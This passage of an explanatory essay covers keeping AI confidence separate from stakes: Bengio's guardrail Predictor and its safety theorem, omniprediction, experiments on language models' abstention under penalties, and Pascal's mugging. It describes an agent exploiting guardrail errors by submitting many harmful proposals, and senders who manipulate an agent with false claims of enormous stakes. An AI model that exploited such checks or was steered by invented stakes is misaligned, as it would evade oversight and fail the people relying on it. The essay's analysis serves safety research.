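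The designers' values enter through the description of harm and the threshold. Because the rule compares odds, a rise from one in a million to ten in a million counts the same as a rise from 1% to 9.2%, although the second adds about 9,000 times as much risk. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is safe. A doctor in an emergency may need one, and Bengio and colleagues say that such cases require a separate analysis. They don't claim to know how to define harm, and they write that a definition that could withstand a system searching for loopholes would "arguably already solve the alignment problem".

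### How likely is a dangerous Predictor?

A guardrail fails if the Predictor underestimates harm. The paper's main safety result limits the chance that training produces a Predictor that underestimates harm enough to be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. They measure this risk using P_n, the ideal posterior, because nobody knows the true probabilities.

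Training involves chance, starting with the network's random initial settings, so it could produce many different Predictors. Sort the Predictors that random settings could produce into narrow bands according to their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, and C a limit on how many times training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. Then at every step of training,

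chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

After training, the dangerous share in each band is at most C times its original share, and so at most C × R, which means the average over all bands is also at most C × R. The theorem also assumes that training never produces Predictors that the random settings could not have produced. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the limit rises to 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

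The argument therefore depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a Predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users, with 100 critical moments in each user's conversations. If 1% of Predictors made a mistake at any given moment, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

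Mistakes in neural networks are often not independent, though, because a network applies what it has learned in one conversation to all the others. If 1% of Predictors had a single blind spot about slow manipulation that caused all 10,000 mistakes, the dangerous share would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues say their calculation is only illustrative and the theorem doesn't rely on independence. They also acknowledge that dangerous Predictors might not be rare if many Predictors with the same loss make the same kind of harmful error.

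For C, they argue that training never rewards a Predictor for causing harm, so it could favour dangerous ones only by accident. This is plausible, but it is an assumption of the theorem, not a result. Nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice. Researchers could look for dangerous Predictors within a narrow band. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

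A simpler argument doesn't need C. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach P_n, and would then be as safe as P_n behind the same guardrail. This requires P_n to be safe enough over a whole series of answers, because many answers that each add an acceptable risk could together add too much.

The safety result covers only dangerous tendencies that arise within the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, adversarial questions, groups of interacting Predictors, and agents that use the Predictor. They also leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant dangers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the argument "not an absolute guarantee".

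The paper proposes experiments but reports no results from a prototype. In November 2026, Be Giant described the system as still under construction. When an audience member asked which part of the plan was most likely to be difficult, Bengio said in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025) that he couldn't completely rule out drift in the meanings of the Predictor's internal statements. "This medicine is safe" might come to mean something closer to "experts call this medicine safe", and the Predictor would then answer a different question from the one the doctor asked.

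### One predictor for many losses

*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) proves that a more limited separation is possible for ordinary prediction tasks. It considers a developer who doesn't know in advance how harmful each error will be. The same test for an infectious disease might inform both whether someone may go for a stroll and whether she may work in a nursing home. The developer could train a new system for each decision, but would prefer to train one predictor and account for the harm from errors afterwards.

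A model trained to minimize one loss can discard information needed to minimize another. In one example from the preprint, an outcome is 0 with probability 0.4 and otherwise equally likely to be anywhere between 0.8 and 1. The mean, 0.54 (printed as 0.45 in the preprint), minimizes average squared error, while the median, about 0.83, minimizes average absolute error. Someone who has only one of these numbers can't work out the other.

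An omnipredictor f avoids this problem for a whole class of losses. For every loss function ℓ in the class, there must be a rule k that turns the prediction into an action such that

average ℓ(y, k(f(x))) ≤ lowest average ℓ(y, c(x)) + δ.

Here x is what the developer knows about a case, y is the outcome, c is any rule from a chosen set of competing rules, and δ is a small allowance. The rule c may be the best in that set for the particular loss. The rule k depends on the loss but needs no further data, like a decision threshold applied to a probability.

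Gopalan and colleagues obtain omnipredictors from multicalibration, a condition that other researchers developed to make predictions fair to different groups. When patients are grouped by predicted risk, the prediction for each risk group must match how often the disease occurs in it, and within each risk group the competing rules must have almost no correlation with who is ill. To do much better than treating everyone in a risk group alike, a competing rule would have to tend to treat the sick and the healthy differently, which multicalibration prevents.

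For convex losses, the allowance is

δ = 2αB + ε,

where α measures the remaining correlation, B is how steeply the loss can change with the action, and ε is a small technical term that is zero in the following example. (A loss is convex if a compromise between two actions never costs more than the average of their costs.) Suppose α is 0.01. If a missed disease and a false alarm each cost 1, then B is 1 and δ is 0.02. If a missed disease costs 19, B is 19 and δ rises to 0.38, more than a third of the cost of a false alarm for every patient. To bring it back to 0.02, α must fall to about 0.0005. Higher stakes thus call for a more carefully calibrated predictor, but don't call for a different probability.

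The guarantee requires a learning method that can do slightly better than guessing whenever one of the competing rules does well. The omnipredictor may also have to be more complex than any of those rules, which is a problem when memory is limited. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, prove that multicalibration is strictly harder to achieve than omniprediction, so Gopalan and colleagues' method requires more data than necessary. Other methods treat training as a game against the worst loss, but they can produce complicated predictors that choose their answers partly at random. Gibbs and Tibshirani give a more direct method that avoids this randomness.

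Training a predictor to work for many loss functions need not take much more data than training it for one. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) gives a method for predictions made one after another. Its error bound matches the best possible for a single loss, except for a factor that grows very slowly with the number of predictions. The data requirement can be much larger when there are more than two possible outcomes. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026) cites a method for a broad class of losses in which each additional outcome multiplies the number of examples needed by about one over the permitted error, or about ten for an error of 0.1.

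An omnipredictor can also miss patterns that its competing rules don't capture. Suppose three fair coins are tossed and the outcome is 1 if the number of heads is even. No single coin or weighted sum of the coins is correlated with the outcome. A predictor that always answers 50% is therefore perfectly multicalibrated for weighted sums, but anyone who relies on it to guess the outcome will be wrong half the time. The simple rule "guess 1 if there are at least two heads" is wrong only a quarter of the time. The guarantee doesn't cover this rule because the rule applies a cut-off to a sum. Gopalan and colleagues use the same example to show that the guarantee can fail for losses that aren't convex.

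These results assume that predictions don't influence outcomes. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) extends omniprediction to cases where they do. The paper shows that one predictor can still serve many competing goals if a prediction about a person can change what happens to her but not the characteristics it was based on. A school might use such a predictor to decide which pupils to tutor, but the result wouldn't cover pupils who changed their recorded characteristics to qualify.

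### Accurate predictions and bad goals

An accurate world model can help a planner pursue a harmful goal. If the hospital scored outcomes by its fees, and medicine B earned ten times as much as medicine A, the planner would prescribe B to everyone even though all its predictions were correct. Bengio and colleagues say that a system can be an agent with goals even if its Predictor isn't one. LawZero adds that the Predictor can estimate whether an action is likely to violate a moral principle but doesn't have the goal of upholding it. When an audience member asked Bengio how human values would enter the larger system, he answered that society should decide what counts as wrong, preferably democratically.

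Values also influence what the world model learns. If nobody records patients' pain, the model can't predict it and the planner can't take it into account. Bengio and colleagues require a minimum share of the Predictor's training to go to questions about harm, and the designers' definition of H determines which questions those are. As with the robot that took extra samples of dangerous states, the stakes can affect what the Predictor trains on without biasing its answers, because the target for each question is still P_n.

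A planner can also turn random errors into a bias. Suppose 100 plans are all worth exactly 0, and the world model's estimates of their values are correct on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The planner chooses the plan with the highest estimate, which is the plan the model has overestimated most. That estimate will be about 2.5 on average. Engineers can reduce this bias by evaluating the chosen plan again with fresh data.

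The same problem affects a guardrail that checks an untrusted agent. In LawZero's design, a separate generator proposes hypotheses and arguments. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the generator needn't be neutral, because a neutral estimator evaluates whatever it proposes. But if a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful proposal in 1,000, and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 1,000 harmful proposals has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. Bengio said in the same talk that agents working with the guardrail would have to be designed not to exploit its weaknesses. The Scaffold could also limit how many proposals an agent may submit, or stop the agent after several rejections.

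## Whether language models keep confidence apart from stakes

If a system has a separate predictor, engineers can inspect its probabilities before anything acts on them. In an ordinary language model, the same network produces both the stated confidence and the decision whether to answer, so only experiments can show whether the stakes affect that confidence.

Those experiments need to test both whether stated confidence stays the same when the stakes change but the evidence doesn't, and whether decisions follow the threshold L/(1 + L). A model could pass the first test by reporting 95% confidence at every penalty, yet fail the second by answering even when the threshold is above 95%.

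### Confidence under rising penalties

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* introduces RiskEval, a test in which ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, received exam questions along with the scoring rules. A correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. The models also had to state their confidence. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam, which is much harder than either.

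Average stated confidence, accuracy and calibration hardly changed as the penalty grew a thousandfold, but neither did the models' decisions. They went on answering nearly everything, even at a penalty of 100, where the threshold for answering is 99% confidence. A model unaffected by the penalty will pass any test for insulated confidence, so flat confidence would be better evidence of insulation in a model whose decisions did respond to the penalty.

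The confidence was also often badly wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4.1-mini stated an average confidence of 91%, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 84 percentage points.

### One patient, several scoring rules

Yamin and colleagues tested language models for prize independence, the requirement that a stated probability not depend on the task it is for. They used 200 cases from each of four diagnostic problems: heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. They asked each model for the probability of disease five times per case, then asked again after saying that they would score the answer by squared error or by absolute error. In another prompt, they told the model to use Bayesian reasoning.

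The table gives averages over the four problems, in percentage points.

| Model | Spread across repeats of the standard prompt | Change when told "squared error" | Change when told "absolute error" | Change when told to reason as a Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 8.9 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 11.0 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 20.3 |
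| Llama-4 Scout | 9.7 | 21.8 | 21.7 | 26.6 |

Naming a scoring rule changed the probabilities from GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 about as much as asking the same question again did. For Llama-4 Scout, the change was more than twice as large. This comparison slightly overstates how stable GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 are, because the changes are between averages of five answers, and averaging removes some of the random variation. Chance alone should produce a change of roughly 0.63 times the spread among repeated answers, or about 5.6 points for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 7.0 with minimal reasoning. The change Yamin and colleagues measured with high reasoning is close to that figure, but the change with minimal reasoning could include a small real effect.

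The absolute-error result also bears on honesty. Suppose a model estimates a 70% chance that a patient has a disease. If it reports 70%, its expected absolute error is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, but if it reports 100%, the expected error is only 0.30. Reporting 0% or 100% therefore minimizes expected absolute error, whereas reporting 70% minimizes expected squared error. GPT-5's answers were about as stable under one rule as under the other, so it probably wasn't adjusting its answers to improve its score. It may have been reporting its estimate whatever the rule, or it may not have taken the rule into account.

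Matching human performance would not be a high standard. Yamin and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Ronayne and colleagues in which more than half of the participants failed a test of prize independence. The diagnosis experiment varied only how the researchers would score an answer, not how much a mistake would harm the patient.

### Good outcomes and bad ones

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for a different influence of values on probabilities. They wrote 60 short scenarios about exams, businesses, health and similar matters, and asked 16 models for the chance of success and, separately, the chance of failure. Their measure of bias is

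skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

A positive skew counts as optimistic and a negative one as pessimistic. Fourteen models were optimistic, with scores from +4.2 to +16.6, and two were pessimistic, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7). When a scenario stated the base rate, such as a 25% acceptance rate, the models repeated it and the skew was zero.

However, the formula is the same as P(success) + P(failure) − 100, and swapping the two probabilities doesn't change it. A model that gives success 70% and failure 15% scores −15, which counts as pessimism. A model that gives 40% and 70% scores +10, which counts as optimism, even though it rates success as less likely and failure as more likely than the first model does. A model that gives 80% and 20% when the true chance of success is 50% is too optimistic, but it scores zero because its probabilities add up to 100%. Cho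 and Koshiyama's scores therefore show that 14 models gave success and failure probabilities that add up to more than 100%, and two gave probabilities that add up to less. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, put both success and failure above 50% on average. This incoherence could come from a tendency to overrate whatever event the question mentions.

Their evidence about the cause is still useful. They compared 11 models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. The skew fell in all five pairs from the Qwen family, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and rose in all four Llama pairs, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. The two models in each pair had the same architecture and initial training, so post-training must have caused the shifts. A developer who wants reliable probabilities should test the finished assistant as well as the model it came from.

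Even a better measure of optimism would test how a model's confidence changes with whether an outcome is good or bad, not with how much is at stake. *OptimismBench* comes closest to varying the stakes when it changes whom a scenario concerns, from "a person" to "you" or "your friend". This change moved the results for the two models tested by less than 2 points.

### Whether decisions follow the penalty

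The models tested in RiskEval were poor at deciding whether to answer or abstain. When the penalty for a wrong answer on Humanity's Last Exam was 10 or more, GPT-5-mini made the right choice given its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) reports similar results from 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The study compared prompts that mentioned no penalty for wrong answers with prompts that set a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model chose "I don't know" at any penalty, although it was a listed option and the models got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that gets 6% wrong averages 0.94 − 0.06 × 100 = −5.06 points per question, while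 one that always abstained would score 0.

Some models wrote out the right reasoning and then gave an answer that didn't follow from it. On a problem about two salaries, where a wrong answer would lose 5 points, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the question didn't say how much one of the salaries had risen and that the safest answer was "I don't know". Then it gave a figure, which was wrong.

On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, though, some models did abstain more often when the prompt mentioned a penalty. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of questions when the prompt mentioned no penalty and on 20.8% when the penalty was 100. DeepSeek-V3's abstention rate rose from 1.6% to 10.9%.

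Models have responded more clearly when they are told the threshold and don't have to calculate L/(1 + L). Kalai and colleagues, who proposed stating thresholds in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this on four frontier models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports that all four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than if they had abstained on every question.

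Kumaran and colleagues varied the threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers, plus a fifth option that meant asking a better-informed model for advice. GPT-4o chose the fifth option more often as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. If C is its confidence in percent, estimated from its output probabilities, the threshold at which it abstained half the time was about

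T = 1.80 × C − 97.6.

A model that followed the instruction exactly would switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold rose above its confidence. GPT-4o switched earlier. When its confidence was 80%, it already abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%, and when its confidence was 60%, it did so at a threshold of only 10%. The switch was also gradual, so it sometimes answered when its confidence was well below the threshold and abstained when its confidence was well above it.

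Three other models also used their confidence. DeepSeek gave it about the same weight as the stated threshold, Qwen3-Next 80B gave it more, and Gemma 3 27B gave it less. Gemma almost never abstained until the researchers reworded the prompt. They tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%, so Gemma's results show what it can do with a favourable wording.

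### Abstaining without following the threshold

A model that abstains often may still be ignoring the stakes. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (November 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) from the OLMo, Tulu and SmolLM families. The prompt gave a threshold t and offered t points for abstaining, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Some prompts also included an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain".

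At a threshold of 0.75, that line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. But raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although the rule requires abstention to rise. An evaluator who tested only the prompt with the extra line, at one threshold, might have concluded that these models were very careful.

In one of the 12 versions, the model declined to answer 40% of the questions at one threshold but answered them at a higher one. An agent that followed the rule with fixed beliefs would not do that. Either the model wasn't applying the rule consistently or the stated threshold was changing its beliefs, and it is impossible to tell which from its decisions.

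To find out at which step the models failed to follow the rule, the study also gave them the probability that an answer was correct and asked whether to submit it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, they averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. These two could partly compare a stated probability with the threshold, but they hardly applied the threshold when judging their own answers. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

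### Why the results conflict

| Study | Models | What the prompt varied | Effect on abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* | Ten, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash | Penalty, 0.1 to 100 | Almost none |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | Eleven, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Penalty, none to 100 | None on medical questions; up to 16 points on graduate science |
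| Kumaran and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek, Qwen3-Next 80B | Threshold, 0% to 100% | Rose with the threshold; Gemma needed a reworded prompt |
| *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* | Twelve open versions, 3 to 8 billion parameters | Threshold, 0.5 to 0.9 | −0.8 points |

Differences between models explain only part of this. GPT-4o never abstained on the medical questions, even with 100 points at stake, but in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues it abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. Kumaran and colleagues told the model to estimate its confidence first, gave it the threshold, and offered advice from a better-informed model instead of a bare "I don't know". Their questions also came from a deliberately hard set. Any of these differences could matter, and no experiment has separated them all.

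The difficulty of the questions clearly plays some part, since GPT-4o responded to the same penalties on graduate science. A model that is 99.5% sure of a sum should answer even if the penalty for a wrong answer is 100, so an abstention rate that stays flat as penalties rise may be partly justified on school mathematics. A flat rate isn't justified on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models RiskEval tested were usually wrong.

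Splitting up the task also seems to help. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* summarises an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2025) in which frontier models made better decisions on multiple-choice questions when the prompts separated answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected value. This suggests that models can often do the individual steps but fail to combine them.

The newest model in the three studies at the top of the table is Gemini 3 Flash, which Google released in December 2025. More capable models have appeared since, and the older models' flat response to penalties is weak evidence about how the newer ones behave.

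### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model gives a usable probability but makes poor decisions with it, a separate program can make the decision. In the RiskEval study, researchers used each model's stated confidence to calculate whether it should have answered. They divided each score by 1 plus the penalty so that scores could be compared across penalties. On Humanity's Last Exam, this rule improved all ten models' scores at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.69 to about zero, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from −0.52 to −0.17.

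All ten scores were still below zero, so a program that never answered would have scored higher. The threshold was right, but the models' confidence was too high. On the graduate science questions, where the models were better calibrated, the gains averaged over all penalties were smaller, at 0.02 to 0.16, but nine of the ten models scored above zero.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tried recalibrating the probabilities before applying the threshold. When the calibration used correct answers from the same pool of questions, the external rule became stricter as the threshold rose, as it should. It answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, and at 0.5 it clearly outscored the "I abstain" prompt. When the study calibrated on one set of trivia questions and applied the result to another, the rule answered 29% of questions at 0.75 and scored worse than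 abstaining on everything. A hospital that calibrated on one group of patients and applied the result to another could have the same problem.

### Does confidence drive the decision?

An external threshold also keeps the decision consistent with the stated probability, which models don't always do on their own. Pal and colleagues (2025) had language models bet on events and found that the models often didn't bet in the direction of their own beliefs, like a forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 60% but sells for $0.40 a ticket that pays $1 if it rains.

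Yamin and colleagues found milder inconsistencies. In their diagnosis tasks, GPT-5 with high reasoning became steadily more inclined to diagnose a disease as its stated probability rose. But adding the patient's true condition to the stated probability still reduced the error in predicting GPT-5's decisions by 0.2% to 11.5%, depending on the task. For DeepSeek R1 on childhood fever, it reduced the error by 23%. A test of the stated probability alone could therefore miss an effect of the stakes on whatever else drives the decision.

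GPT-4o in the threshold experiment provides a better test of insulation than RiskEval's models, because its decisions did change with the threshold. Kumaran and colleagues measured its confidence before they mentioned thresholds or abstention, and that earlier confidence still helped predict its decisions at every threshold. One would expect this if the instruction changed the model's decision rule but not its underlying belief. This evidence is indirect, though, because they didn't ask for a new statement of confidence at each threshold.

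When the researchers read the output probabilities with the threshold already in the prompt, the probabilities of the four answers now largely reflected the decision whether to answer. The probabilities of the four answers and of abstaining add up to 100%, so anything that makes the model more likely to abstain lowers the total for the answers. An experimenter who treated the answer probabilities as the model's beliefs could easily conclude that higher stakes had weakened those beliefs.

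To test causation, Kumaran and colleagues altered Gemma's internal activity while it was answering. Shifting the activity towards the pattern associated with low confidence raised the abstention rate to 66.5%, and shifting it towards the pattern associated with high confidence lowered the rate to 7.0%. They estimate that shifts of probability between answering and abstaining account for about two thirds of the effect. However, they had found the two patterns by comparing cases in which the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with cases in which it barely did. The patterns may therefore have reflected the model's willingness to answer as well as its belief that it was right.

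### Training a model for one penalty

Developers can put the penalty for wrong answers into training instead of relying on a prompt or an external rule. Mohamadi and colleagues trained small models with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. On difficult mathematics problems, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised its abstention rate from almost nothing to 34%. They also trained one model on a mixture of penalties, with the current penalty stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across penalties, far less than the variation among models trained separately on each penalty.

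They compared their method with a model trained to state its confidence, and applied the usual threshold to that confidence. The average scores per question follow from the rates they report.

| Model | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence model with external threshold | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Trained at penalty 1 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Trained at penalty 10 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

At a penalty of 10, the model trained for that penalty did twice as well as the confidence model, which counts against keeping confidence apart from stakes. The threshold for answering at that penalty is 91%, and the confidence model gave many correct answers a lower confidence than that, so it abstained on 55% of the problems. Recalibrating its confidence might have narrowed the gap.

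At a penalty of 1, the model trained at penalty 10 did much worse than the confidence model because it still abstained on a third of the problems. Decision-focused learning has the same weakness when the stakes change.

### The severity effect in people

None of these experiments changes how severe a real outcome would be while holding the evidence fixed. Psychologists have done this with people. In *Estimating the probability of negative events*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) showed participants an objective display of how likely an event was. Participants judged a controllable event more likely when its consequences were extremely bad than when they were fairly neutral, even though the display showed the same probability in both cases.

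Harris, Corner and Hahn propose an explanation for this in which the stakes change what people report, not what they believe. Underestimating the chance of a preventable disaster usually does more harm than overestimating it, so people may report a higher number to be safe. Suppose a woman thinks the chance of a leak is equally likely to be anywhere between 10% and 20%. If each point of error does the same harm in either direction, her best single estimate is 15%. If each point of underestimation does four times as much harm as a point of overestimation, her view of the leak stays the same but her best estimate rises to 18%, the figure she thinks has an 80% chance of being high enough.

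The explanation is plausible for people who expect others to act on their estimates. It could also apply to language models, because developers train them on human text and approval. Even so, a hospital that applied its own cautious threshold to the 18% would count the harm twice.

RiskEval found no such shift in models, but a 100-point exam deduction is a poor substitute for a death. A better test would have models estimate the probability of a reaction to a medicine from the same records, once with a rash at stake and once with a death, as in the hospital example. The wording would need care. In *OptimismBench*, adding one favourable sentence to a scenario rather than one unfavourable sentence changed the estimate by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sentences about a founder's experience ought to change an estimate of a company's success, and a careless description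 of a fatal reaction could likewise hint at the patient's risk.

Researchers should also have the model make a decision, to check that its choices reflect the difference between a rash and a death. They could then offer it small bets on whether the reaction will occur, with the same prizes in both versions. If the stated probability rose when the reaction was fatal but the model's bets stayed the same, the model would probably be reporting a higher probability than it believes, out of caution, as Harris, Corner and Hahn think people do. If its bets changed too, that would be better evidence that the stakes had changed its belief.

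## False claims about high stakes

A stakes claim is a statement to an agent about how much depends on its decision, such as that a patient could die. A researcher who makes such a claim to a model knows whether it is true. Once a system is in use, anyone who writes to it can make the same claim, and the system often can't check it. People can use false stakes claims to control the agent.

Suppose the hospital system is 97% confident that a medicine is safe, and someone sends it a message insisting that a mistake would be a disaster. The message might lower the system's confidence in the medicine, but it should do so only if it contains evidence that the medicine is unsafe, such as a report that the patient once reacted badly to a similar drug.

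The message could also leave the system's confidence at 97% but raise the confidence it requires before acting, so that it withholds the medicine. (An encroacher would add that the system no longer knows the medicine is safe.) Or the sender could claim that an enormous reward or harm depends on whether the system does what he wants. The system might remain almost certain that doing it would achieve nothing, but do it anyway because the expected utility is so high.

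Insulation prevents a bare plea from changing the system's confidence in the medicine, but the plea can still raise the threshold or make a useless action look worthwhile.

### How a claim can stop an agent from acting

Suppose a correct recommendation earns 1 point, an error loses 9, and making no recommendation scores 0, so the decision threshold is 0.90. An agent with a credence of 0.97 that recommending a medicine is correct will recommend it. If someone tells the agent that an error would lose 99 points and it believes them, the threshold rises to 0.99 and the agent no longer recommends the medicine.

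It needn't believe him, though. If it gives his claim a credence of only 5%, and otherwise expects an error to cost 9, the expected cost of an error is

0.05 × 99 + 0.95 × 9 = 13.5.

The threshold is then 13.5/14.5, or about 0.93, and the agent recommends the medicine after all. But the sender can name a larger number.

| Claimed cost of an error | Credence in the claim | Expected cost of an error | Threshold | Choice at 0.97 |
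|---|---|---|---|---|
| no claim | – | 9 | 0.90 | act |
| 99 | 100% | 99 | 0.99 | abstain |
| 99 | 5% | 13.5 | 0.93 | act |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | about 50,009 | 0.99998 | abstain |

With a credence of 0.97, the agent acts as long as the expected cost of an error is below 0.97/0.03, or about 32.3. If the claimed cost is N and the agent's credence in the claim is q, it therefore keeps acting only if

q × N + (1 − q) × 9 < 32.3.

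For large N, this means q must be below about 23/N. The agent can give up to 26% credence to a claim of 99 and still act. For a claim of a million, the limit is about one in 43,000, and for a claim of a billion, one in 43 million. So if the agent's credence stops falling at some level, however low, a sender who names a big enough number will get his way.

### Pascal's mugging

The same arithmetic can lead an agent to give something away. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back ten times as much the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at about one in a thousand. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents, but Pascal answers that the mugger is much less likely to deliver 20,000 livres than 100. As long as Pascal's credence falls quickly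 enough as the promise grows, no offer gives him reason to hand over the wallet.

So the mugger instead says that he has magical powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. That probability applies to promises of every size, so the mugger now only has to promise enough. Pascal values his 10 livres at one happy day, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days in exchange for the equivalent of one, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

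The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky invented the problem in his 2007 blog post *Pascal's Mugging*. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill an unimaginably large number of people if refused. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if somebody tried this as a joke on an AI that calculated its probabilities strictly.

One standard way to set such probabilities before seeing any evidence is to favour hypotheses that a short computer program can describe. Each extra bit (binary digit) in the program halves the probability, so 20 extra bits make a hypothesis about a million times less probable. Under this rule, credence in a threat against N people falls far more slowly than 1/N, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. To offset a threat against 10^100 people, the stranger's story would have to take about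 332 bits to describe, which is plausible for a story about magic powers. To offset a threat against 10^(10^100) people, it would have to take more than 10^100 bits, although the number itself fits on half a line.

Pascal might reply that the mugger is just as likely to do the opposite of what he promises, so the two possibilities cancel out. Yudkowsky answers that an AI would have to compute both probabilities, and nothing guarantees that they would be exactly equal. Even the slightest difference, multiplied by a number this large, would outweigh everything else the AI cared about.

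The agent can also think of such possibilities by itself, without a mugger. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) considers an agent that gives some probability to every environment a computer program could generate. Suppose the agent's utility depends on what it perceives, and a program can find experiences worth more than any given amount. De Blanc constructs a series of environments whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink, so that infinitely many of them each add at least 1 to the expected utility. The total is then infinite or undefined for every policy, so the agent can't compare its options. De Blanc's earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), proves for a similar model that a computable utility function avoids this problem if and only if it is bounded, meaning that all utilities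 stay between two fixed limits.

### Does the leverage penalty break insulation?

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason why credence should fall as the claimed number of lives grows. If one person's choice decides the fate of N people, only about one person in N can be that person. Someone who knows nothing about her position should therefore give a probability of about 1/N to being the one who decides. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). Under this penalty, a stranger's offer to save N lives for five dollars has an expected value of about one life, whatever N is.

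At first sight, this violates insulation by lowering a credence because more is at stake. Yudkowsky himself objected to a cruder version of the idea in the discussion of his 2007 post. He argued that physicists had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and couldn't skip the calculation by assuming that anything so terrible must be improbable.

The leverage penalty is different because it depends on how many people one choice controls, which is a fact about the world. The penalty is the same whether their fate is good or bad, and an agent that cared nothing for strangers would apply the same penalty to the claim that it controlled a million of them. "He can save a thousand people" and "he can save a million people" are also different claims, so an agent with insulated beliefs can give them different credences. The agent can therefore treat the size of the claim as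 evidence against it while keeping its beliefs insulated.

This defence fails if the mugger threatens something that the penalty doesn't count. Commenters on the 2007 post suggested that he could threaten to create vast numbers of suffering pigs, or promise N units of whatever the agent dislikes. Reasoning about which person one is likely to be gives the agent little reason to doubt a threat about pigs. *Pascal's Muggle* offers a version of the penalty that counts every point in a network of causes and effects, which would include the pigs. But a single event that the agent considers N times as bad as a death might involve very few such points. To resist that threat, the agent would have to doubt the event because it would be so bad, and its beliefs would no longer be insulated from the stakes.

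The penalty can also make an agent too hard to convince. In Yudkowsky's story, the mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers, but his victim still can't believe that he will save 10^(10^100) people, because nobody's senses could ever provide enough evidence to overcome such a low starting probability. The victim later has to reject a colleague's simple equations for dark energy, even though they fit all the data, because they imply that people on Earth could affect an equally vast number of descendants.

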